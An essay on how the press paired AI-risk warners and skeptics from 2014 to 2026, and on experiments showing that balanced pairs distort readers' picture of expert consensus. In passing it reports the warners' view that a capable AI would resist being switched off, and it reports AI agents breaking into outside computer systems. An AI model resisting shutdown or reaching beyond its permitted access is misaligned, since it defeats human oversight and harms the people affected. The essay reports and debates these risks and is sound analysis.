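Until 2023, critics could object that neither speaker in most of the famous pairings did AI research. That objection became much weaker in the spring. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had sounded much like LeCun in 2015, said that seeing AI become a possible threat had made him feel "lost". Both men had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and the press called all three the "godfathers of AI". LeCun still thought the danger absurd, so reporters could now pair a warner and a skeptic who had won the same prize for work in the same field.

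On 31 May, Fortune (2023) wrongly included LeCun when it reported that all three godfathers of AI were warning the industry to slow down. Two weeks later, the magazine put his dissent in the headline of Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun had told a press event in Paris that the idea of a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor quoted about 90 words from LeCun and three from Hinton and Bengio combined. LeCun's talk was the news that week, but the article gave hardly any of Hinton's and Bengio's reasons.

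The "almost half" in Taylor's headline were 42% of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, who said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. The other 58% said this could never happen. The headline therefore set a minority of business leaders against one eminent scientist, and it did not show what AI researchers as a group thought.

LeCun granted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and that engineers would make AI safe as they had made turbojets safe. He argued that people could always turn the machine off, and that nobody would go ahead with a design they knew to be unsafe. But the warners expect a capable system to have reasons to resist being turned off, and they doubt that a company will hold back while its rivals go ahead.

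At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven named Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among hundreds of scientists, executives and politicians who had spoken up. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* also include Stuart Russell, David Silver of Google DeepMind and Anca Dragan of Berkeley. Lila Ibrahim signed too, three years before a headline presented her as disagreeing with Musk.

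After this, nobody could reasonably write that "real" AI researchers weren't worried. But the statement had the same weakness as Scott Alexander's 2015 list, because it didn't show how many researchers had read it and declined to sign. It also gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both have signed it.

### The Munk Debate

The two camps met on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

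Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. Tegmark put the risk above 10% and asked his opponents for their estimates. LeCun agreed that superhuman machines were coming but expected people to keep them docile, and he thought AI about as likely as an asteroid to cause extinction. Mitchell doubted that such machines would arrive in the foreseeable future and considered the talk of extinction a distraction from real harms. The yes-or-no motion put her and LeCun on the same side, although they disagreed about a central point.

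Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The official result was a swing of three points against the motion, to roughly 64% to 36%, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Figures that circulated soon afterwards put the result at 61% to 39%. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the audience had to vote later by email, and it is unclear how many did.

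A shift of three points, or even six, could easily come from a change in who voted. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the totals can't show how many people switched. If 9% of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost six points and gained three, so the net loss would still be three points even though three times as many people had changed their minds. Any random switching of this sort also hurts the side that starts with more supporters, because it has more to lose.

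### One dissenter or a divided field

Critics can argue that the new pairings gave one dissenter half the coverage. Two of the three prizewinners were warning of the risk, so a story that divides its space equally between the camps gives LeCun twice as much as Hinton or Bengio. Hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement, while news stories repeatedly used the same LeCun quotation. ABC News used it in July 2023 as its first example of "AI luminaries" who had balked, in a story excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

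LeCun evidently thought more researchers agreed with him than that. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported that in October 2023 he asked experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up, and he and Bengio argued in the Facebook comments. If many skeptical researchers were keeping quiet, a count of signatures would exaggerate how isolated he was.

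Three prizewinners are too few to represent a field with tens of thousands of members, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey is a much better guide. It supports the second reading, that the pairings showed a real split, on the question most of these stories raised. If "poses an existential threat" means at least a 5% chance of extinction, 58% of the researchers surveyed agreed, and two speakers on each side represented them quite well. If it means that extinction is probable, Bengio and Tegmark got far more room than the share of researchers who hold that view would justify, though neither needed to defend that claim.

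A headline that set LeCun's phrase "preposterously ridiculous" against a warning from Hinton overstated support for outright dismissal, since only about one researcher in nine came close to calling the worry baseless. LeCun's reasons were more widely shared. Many researchers doubted that AI systems would seek power, so a story that quoted him on this would have represented a large part of the field.

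The charge of false balance depends partly on the premise that readers treat the quoted speakers as evidence of what AI researchers think. That premise is easier to believe now, because readers have better reason to treat Hinton and LeCun this way than they had with Musk and Zuckerberg. A poor choice of speakers can therefore mislead them more. One sentence about the survey would have prevented most of the misunderstanding.

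### The AI Doc and the opposite complaint

The complaint that warners get too much room was raised again in 2026 over the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached theaters on 27 March. One of its two directors, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father, and he asks leading voices in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the film in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. Her main example was that it puts Fei-Fei Li, "a pioneering computer scientist", next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

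Yudkowsky did write Harry Potter fan fiction. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a reviewer quoted in Weiss-Blatt's article points out, and has argued about AI and extinction for more than twenty years. He doesn't have Li's standing as a scientist, but she earned hers in computer vision, which doesn't make her an authority on whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. If Roher had paired Hinton with Li, Weiss-Blatt's objection would have disappeared, even if Hinton had made the same arguments as Yudkowsky.

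Weiss-Blatt defines false balance as treating two views as equally valid when the evidence "overwhelmingly supports one side", but she cites no survey of researchers and doesn't say what Li tells the director. Her charge is strongest against Yudkowsky's position. In the film he speaks of the "abrupt extermination" of humanity, which he regards as close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but few researchers in 2023 thought extinction even probable. The charge fails against the milder claim that the risk is serious, because around half of researchers that year gave extinction at least a 10% chance.

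Of the 19 interviewees Weiss-Blatt names, she groups seven with the doomers and five with AI ethics. Two others are enthusiasts, four run AI companies, and the last is Li. That is a wide range, but the list doesn't show how much emphasis each side gets, and nobody seems to have timed how long each speaks. Weiss-Blatt objects that the film opens with its most frightening predictions and ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, whose Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for messaging about existential risk. The film presents Harris as standing between the camps. Her best point seems to be that viewers can't judge this for themselves if they don't learn about the grant.

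Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the same complaint about the news, that reporters rarely mentioned the billionaires who fund groups working on existential risk. Readers usually learn that LeCun worked for Meta, so they could fairly expect to learn who pays the warners too.

Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, don't appear to have answered Weiss-Blatt. They could point to the range of guests, which reviewers praised, and to the film being a personal account of Roher's fears rather than a report on expert opinion. In the comments below her article, Weiss-Blatt granted that the film made room for the optimists but said its last part recruits activists. Several reviewers who didn't share her politics on AI also wanted tougher interviews. One complained that Roher gave both doomers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, too much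 time "with little pushback". More equal airtime wouldn't have addressed that complaint about soft questioning.

### Harms that the two-sided frame leaves out

*The AI Doc* also features Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who are on neither side of the usual pairing. They study AI's existing effects on people, such as biased decisions, and many who share their concerns see the extinction debate as a distraction. OODA Loop reproduced a passage in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, compared the 2023 warnings to ghost stories.

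Reporters who did quote such people often used them as extra skeptics. The ABC News story quoted LeCun and then Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who called much of the extinction talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". But LeCun was arguing against rules that would hold AI research back, while Myers West's institute campaigns for tighter control of AI companies. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf has criticized Anthropic, a leading AI company, for a safety policy that concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Sorting people only into "warners" and "skeptics" would put Khlaaf and LeCun in the same camp, although they want nearly opposite things from governments.

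Only about 3% of researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry, which supports this complaint better than either of the other two complaints. A story that offers a choice between extinction and "nothing to worry about" leaves out what most of the researchers said. A newspaper can still run a story about extinction without covering every other danger, because the complaint applies to coverage as a whole. Existential risk came fifth of six kinds of harm in counts of news coverage up to 2024, which is reassuring.

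People who take the risk of extinction seriously usually answer that the two concerns are compatible. Logically they clearly are, and many researchers in the AI Impacts survey held both. Organizations have also acted on both. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI, has the support of an actors' union, a teachers' union and religious groups, alongside Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute.

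This doesn't fully answer the critics, because two compatible worries can still compete for space in the news. Experiments would have to test whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms. Some critics also make the stronger claim that the warnings help AI companies by making their products look powerful. If they are right, more coverage of extinction does damage even when every other harm gets its fair share of space.

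### September 2026

By the spring of 2026, discussion of the subject had faded enough that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Attention returned in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts.

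Coxon was not alone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. It was Hubinger who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, the figure CBS News used in a headline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said a day before Coxon's posts that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" AI development.

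This time, much of the criticism was that reporters had left out the other side. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, Ball complained that they had hardly questioned where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology "surely" know best. On the BBC's Newsnight, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and argued that the industry imposed the whole story on the press. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hinton had left the industry three years earlier to give such warnings.

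Bode (2026) was much angrier in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone, and said Coxon had provided no evidence. But Coxon's quoted warning was about machines that improve themselves, which needn't be conscious to be dangerous. Coxon had also pointed to recent cases in which AI agents got into outside computer systems, as the consumer group Public Citizen noted in its response. Those cases are evidence that companies sometimes fail to control their systems, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

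Bode dismissed Coxon as someone who had been at Anthropic for four months, without mentioning his time at OpenAI. Fortune overstated his tenure in its headline, giving him three years at "the lab". Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies combined, mostly at OpenAI, as the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, explained in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people there believe but was no authority on whether humanity will survive the next five years, and he complained that the media "too rarely" make this distinction.

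Marcus's distinction is useful because Coxon made a claim about expert opinion as well as a forecast. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He can testify that some colleagues believe this, and Hubinger's reply supports him. The number who do is unknown, because the petition included no probability and its 1,100 signers are only part of the companies' staff. Outside the companies, at most about half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a chance of 10% or more, even over a century or longer. The share who would have given 10% for a single decade can't have been much higher and was probably much lower, though opinion may have changed since.

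An interview with Coxon or Hubinger alone therefore made researchers look more united than the evidence supports. Pairing either of them with Marcus would have improved the coverage and been an ordinary use of the balance norm. The critics mostly published their replies separately, in some cases weeks later, and many viewers who saw Coxon on television probably never read them.

That would not have satisfied Lennard (2026), who objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and the use of AI in war while technology executives grow rich. Yet Coxon's charges were partly about how companies behave now. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. If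 he is right, this also casts doubt on LeCun's assurance that people won't build a system they realize is unsafe.

### Where the skeptics stood by December 2026

LeCun's language has become milder. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. In September 2026 he told Axios only that doom was a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He may not have changed his mind, since in 2023 he compared the probability of doom to that of a deadly asteroid, which is also a lot less likely than nuclear war.

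Pinker spent the autumn arguing with Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and gave his arguments in writing, under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing about AI "dishonorable". Eleven years earlier, Alexander had argued that warners and skeptics agreed on most things.

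On 18 November Pinker signed a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement, also organized this one and published it a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

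The signatories include people from opposing sides of the debates about AI risk. Tegmark signed, as did Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Roman Yampolskiy, who had once looked for ways to reduce skepticism among AI researchers, signed alongside Pinker and Marcus. So did Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its "AI-doomer" perspective. Other signatories include Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the harms of current systems; and Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movements behind much of the concern about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a press statement that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

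The statement gives no probability of extinction and doesn't call it likely. A person could sign it because they fear for humanity, because they dislike concentrated power, or because a company looks hypocritical when it builds the thing it warns about. Pinker's signature is therefore no evidence that he now fears extinction, and what he did next suggests he doesn't. Five days later he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that separates AI safety from AI doom. On 27 November he appeared on a podcast episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). According to its summary, he wants "a lot more scrutiny" of the arguments that AI could kill everyone. A reporter could still have called him that week as a skeptic about extinction or as a critic of an AI company's safety record.

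## What a balanced pair does to an audience

Readers who see Hinton's warning next to LeCun's dismissal may conclude that AI researchers are evenly split, even if the article doesn't say so. Psychologists have tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion, mostly with articles about vaccines and climate change. The most useful experiment for AI was about economics, because it included questions on which the experts were divided.

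### Two economists and a full count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, took four statements from a regular poll of economists at leading American universities.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
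| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Koehler showed each of 393 people one statement with its percentages. Some also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. Everyone then judged how much the economists agreed, with the percentages still on the screen. One question asked how likely two economists picked at random were to share an opinion. Anyone could work out from the percentages that the answer was about 87% for the carbon tax and about 35% for the minimum wage.

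People who read the two comments perceived clearly less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares than people who saw only the percentages. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on automation and the minimum wage. The comments also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough about the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy.

The effect was modest, and it didn't show up reliably on one of the three questions about agreement. But Koehler had made it hard to find by giving everyone the exact numbers, which hardly any of the AI stories from 2014 to 2018 did. Seeing the numbers before rather than after the comments made no difference to people's estimates of agreement.

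He had already found something similar in three experiments on film reviews, with 740 people after he excluded those who weren't paying attention. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and guessed its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had widely praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. One group also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review of each film, and this group distinguished less sharply between the two sets of films. The difference was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The group with the excerpts rated the widely praised films between 1.6 and 4.9 points lower.

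The effect was largest in the third experiment, in which participants had to rate each excerpt before they scored the film. Koehler suspects the distortion could also be larger in real news, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

That experiment ended with questions about how far the critics had agreed in general. On these questions, the gap between people who had read the clashing excerpts and people who had seen only the counts was about one standard deviation, much larger than the effect on the scores. This could matter for a subject that newspapers cover through pairings for years, since readers may forget the individual stories and remember only that the experts are always arguing. The result is less alarming because the first group had just read ten pairs of reviews that did contradict each other, so to some extent they were accurately describing what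 they had read.

### Why two comments can compete with a full count

Koehler offers several explanations, but his experiments weren't designed to distinguish between them. The first is that people overlook how the evidence was selected. In an older study he cites, participants watched an interview with a prison guard. They knew the interviewer had picked him because he was unusually cruel, but they still drew conclusions about guards in general from him. A newspaper reader may likewise know that a reporter called LeCun because he disagreed with Hinton, and still treat him as speaking for half of the field.

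*The Illusion of Consensus* found a related failure in four experiments. People were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it traced back to one source as when it came from independent sources. Perhaps readers who saw LeCun's "preposterously ridiculous" in several newspapers in 2023 felt that they had heard from several skeptics rather than one.

A second explanation is that two opposing comments lead people to imagine two camps. People tend to spread their estimates too evenly across categories, which would pull their guess toward half and half. A third explanation is that people notice the conflict and feel generally uncertain, which makes them less willing to give a high estimate of agreement.

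Koehler also considered whether any uninformative comments weaken the effect of the useful numbers on readers. He thinks this less likely, because two typical reviews that agreed with each other didn't weaken it as much as two that clashed. This evidence is fairly thin, since the group that read typical reviews fell between the other two groups and didn't differ reliably from either.

The first three explanations all predict the most harm where experts mostly agree. People who guess that "about half" of experts agree are badly wrong if the true figure is 93%, but almost right if it is 55%.

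### Vaccines and climate change

Most other experiments used topics on which nearly all experts agree, and gave readers no count of expert opinion. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one presented only the claims against, one presented only the claims for, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that believing experts were divided helped make readers less certain, which is the mechanism critics of false balance have in mind.

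*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates. The balanced article affected what readers thought experts believed, and it also made them less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

The results in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science* (Corbett and Durfee, 2004) are harder to interpret. In the experiment, 209 University of Utah students each read one of four versions of a news story about scientists who had found that part of the Antarctic ice sheet was thickening. The students then rated, from 1 to 6, how certain global warming was according to the story. Ratings averaged 2.7 for the plain version and 3.1 for a version that included scientists who disputed the finding, but that difference wasn't reliable. They averaged 4.1 for a version that put the finding in context, for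 example by explaining that earlier studies had found the ice thinning, and 3.7 for a version with both additions.

This is weak evidence that quoting opponents does little harm, because the opponents were on the side of most climate scientists. They were disputing evidence that seemed to count against global warming. If anything, they should have made readers more certain, and the averages lean slightly that way. Quoting an opponent can therefore help when the main source holds the unusual view. A skeptic quoted next to Evan Hubinger in September 2026 might have had this effect.

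Koehler also mentions a 2012 study by Jensen and Hurley in which reading two articles that disagreed made people less certain about one scientific controversy and more certain about another.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker asked 714 Americans to estimate how many climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Some first read a mock news article in which scientists presented evidence for this and other scientists then rejected it. Before the article, some of these people read an account of the studies that put agreement at 97%, or a warning about false balance illustrated by the tobacco industry's staged debates.

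| What people read first | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| The warning, then the article | 70.0% |
| The account of the 97%, then the article | 86.1% |
| The account and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The article lowered the estimate by 5.4 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Estimates from people who had read nothing were already 28 points below the true figure, so a single balanced article explains little of the public's mistake. Years of such articles might explain more of it, but we can't learn that from an experiment with one article.

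The article also had no significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming or supported policies against it. The vaccine experiments did find effects beyond perceived consensus, as did a climate study by McCright and colleagues that Cook and colleagues cite. A balanced pair can evidently change what people think experts believe without changing their own opinion much, and the size of the effect on opinion seems to vary with the subject and the audience.

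*When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Contrarian statements lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a statement of the consensus view appeared beside them. This happened whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. If readers respond to AI stories in the same way, pairs such as Musk and Zuckerberg could have changed their picture of the field even though they knew that neither man was an AI researcher.

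Rapp thinks that presenting two sides as equal may also lead people to choose the more comforting one. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, he described people as reasoning that they needn't worry about climate change if somebody disputes the danger. This is his explanation, and the experiments are not known to have isolated it. If he is right, an even pairing on AI would favor the skeptic, because the skeptic tells readers they can relax.

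### Adding the weight of evidence

Weight-of-evidence reporting keeps both speakers but adds a statement of where most experts stand. It doesn't require reporters to decide who is right. The journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody, whom Koehler quotes, has argued for it, and the BBC's former governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have recommended something similar.

A short pairing about AI, put together from remarks that Musk and LeCun made in 2024, might read:

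> Elon Musk says there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Yann LeCun, a senior AI scientist at Meta, calls the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S."

With the weight of evidence added, it could read:

Elon Musk, who owns an AI company but is not a researcher, says there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Yann LeCun, a senior AI scientist at Meta, calls the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." Researchers are divided, though few think disaster is probable. In a 2023 survey, half of the researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more, and about four in ten put it at 10% or more. Only 15% of those invited took part, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate such odds.

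The second version is still short enough for a news story and keeps both men's quotations. The choice of number matters because the mean answer of 16.2% would make Musk look like a typical researcher, while the median of 5% makes him look more worried than most. Giving the share of researchers whose answers exceed a stated threshold partly avoids this problem by showing that opinions vary.

Experiments suggest that adding information about expert agreement helps a good deal. In Cook and colleagues' study, people who read about the 97% before a balanced article gave much higher estimates than people who had read nothing. Imundo and Rapp instead put a statement about expert agreement after the contrarian arguments, which removed the damage and even raised some estimates. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* reached the more cautious conclusion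 that showing where experts stand can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

Koehler sounds more pessimistic. In the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), a reprint of his newspaper article, he called this kind of reporting "an imperfect remedy". The studies disagree mostly because they used different comparisons. Cook and colleagues compared people who had the numbers and the balanced article with people who had neither, while Koehler compared people who had the numbers and two comments with people who had only the numbers. Both can be right, because adding numbers to a pair leaves readers much better informed than they would otherwise be, but a little worse informed than if they had seen only the numbers. Reporters can hardly leave out quotations altogether, so the first comparison matters more to them.

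The wording probably matters. Koehler cites one study in which it wasn't enough to say that an expert was among the few who disagreed, and another in which numbers worked better when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. By this standard, Fortune's 2017 statement that "many other AI experts" agreed with Zuckerberg was a weak remedy, and there was also little evidence for it.

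A speaker can also attack the numbers. Cook and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which information about the climate consensus lost its benefit once people read a text that denied there was a consensus. Critics of the AI surveys object to the response rates and the questions. If a reporter quotes the 5% and then a skeptic who calls the survey worthless, readers may remember neither, or only the skeptic's dismissal.

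Broadcasters could try to show the weight of opinion by inviting more guests from the larger side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested this in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which reports three experiments with 887 people, nearly all German university students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three guests on each side or five supporters of vaccination against one denier. Outnumbering the denier didn't reliably reduce the harm to participants' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. More than 80% of participants in the second and third experiments remembered how many deniers there were, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

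A brief explanation of false balance before the discussion worked better. Schmid and colleagues tried this in two of the experiments, and it reduced the damage on five of the six measures. It would be harder to use for AI, because viewers would learn that the program might overstate one side but not which one. Viewers of a vaccine debate could probably guess, but viewers of a debate between Bengio and LeCun might discount whichever man they already disagreed with.

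### What the experiments predict for AI

In 2023, 58% of researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, so experts are split on this question, more as they are on the minimum wage than on the carbon tax. Koehler's results therefore predict that a warner and a skeptic who argue about this claim will distort readers' picture of the field very little. His readers saw the exact percentages, but a reader without them who took the pair to mean an even split would be off by only eight percentage points. The pair may also inform people who thought that all serious researchers dismissed the risk, or that all of them were terrified.

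The distortion should be larger when a pair debates either whether AI will probably kill everyone or whether the worry is baseless, because most researchers accepted neither claim.

Koehler's participants could read the exact statement that the economists disagreed about. Readers of AFP's 2017 story had only "a blessing or a curse" and had to guess what the rift was about. If they thought it was about whether AI would destroy humanity, they would have overestimated support for that forecast, even if they were right that researchers were divided about something. Koehler also measured agreement without asking how many economists were uncertain, so the results can't show whether a pair makes readers forget the people in the middle. Forgetting them could be the more important error for AI, where so many researchers thought a disaster possible but unlikely.

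It's also unclear how famous speakers would change the result. Koehler's economists were anonymous silhouettes, and Corbett and Durfee invented the names of their dissenting scientists. Fame could make a comment more memorable and so give it more influence on how readers see the field. It could also reduce that influence if readers think the quarrel is about Musk and Zuckerberg rather than AI. Koehler notes that people with strong existing opinions may find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with, and many people have strong opinions about Musk.

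He suspects that video of two experts arguing would distort perceptions more than a written sentence from each. The television discussion that Schmid and colleagues used doesn't settle this, because they measured attitudes to vaccination rather than perceived consensus, and their video showed little beyond who was speaking.

Koehler acknowledges that an unfamiliar subject could push the result in either direction. Readers who know nothing about AI might rely more on credentials and ignore a dissenter with few supporters, or they might take any disagreement as a sign that nobody knows. This uncertainty would have been greatest in 2014, when most readers were meeting the subject for the first time.

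Researchers could test this directly by showing some people the exchange between Musk and Zuckerberg, some the same words from two unnamed executives, and some no exchange. They would then ask everyone to estimate what share of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more, and what share are unsure. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of fame, and comparing both with the third would show the effect of seeing a balanced pair.

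### What warnings about AI do to people

Other experiments have tested warnings about AI directly, but they address different questions, such as whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks, including apocalyptic ones. Those who saw the apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which generally worried them more than extinction did.

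Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to prove the warners right. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her calling existential risk "sci-fi doom". Its writer found the phrase obnoxious and pointed out that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result. In a University of Zurich press release, she put the conclusion more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

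Her caution is sensible. The result is good evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers stop caring about biased software, but the experiments didn't measure how editors or politicians divide their attention.

Warning of extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages with 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity to their own lives. They wanted to help campaigners mobilize the public, which requires more than worry, so a warning that fails to mobilize people might still change what a newspaper reader believes.

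A live audience can change its views quite a lot in an hour. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

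The respondents' median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

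These people had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and they arrived with a median of about 50%, ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt that they ought to sound more worried after the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these limits. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people reporting the results, but he also published the answers of the experts in the room, which anyone who distrusts him can look at.

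The event also had a host raising objections instead of a true pairing, and a host is a milder opponent than a skeptic who came to win. At the Munk Debate, where the warners faced skeptics, the official vote moved slightly toward the skeptics. Still, the large shift among newcomers suggests that a first encounter with the subject can be unusually persuasive, which may have helped the warners in 2014, when Hawking and Musk got the headlines.

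Kestin and Soares didn't ask what the audience thought AI researchers believed, so their survey measured persuasion rather than perceived consensus. Someone could leave such an event knowing that the typical researcher says 5% and still answer 70% because they found the argument more convincing than the researchers' guesses.

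## Whether the pairing moved public opinion on AI

A story that sets Musk against Zuckerberg could change what readers believe about AI, what they think AI researchers believe, or both. Pollsters have asked people for years about their own views of AI but seem never to have asked what they think researchers believe. The polls can therefore help show whether worry about AI rose or fell while the press ran such stories, but not whether people thought the experts were split.

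### The warnings of late 2014

The best evidence that famous people changed how the public talked about AI comes from Twitter. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) used tweets from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk, and with which risks. Neri and Cozman found that people mostly associated AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular only after the fourth quarter of 2014. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" that October, and the BBC published Hawking's warning in December.

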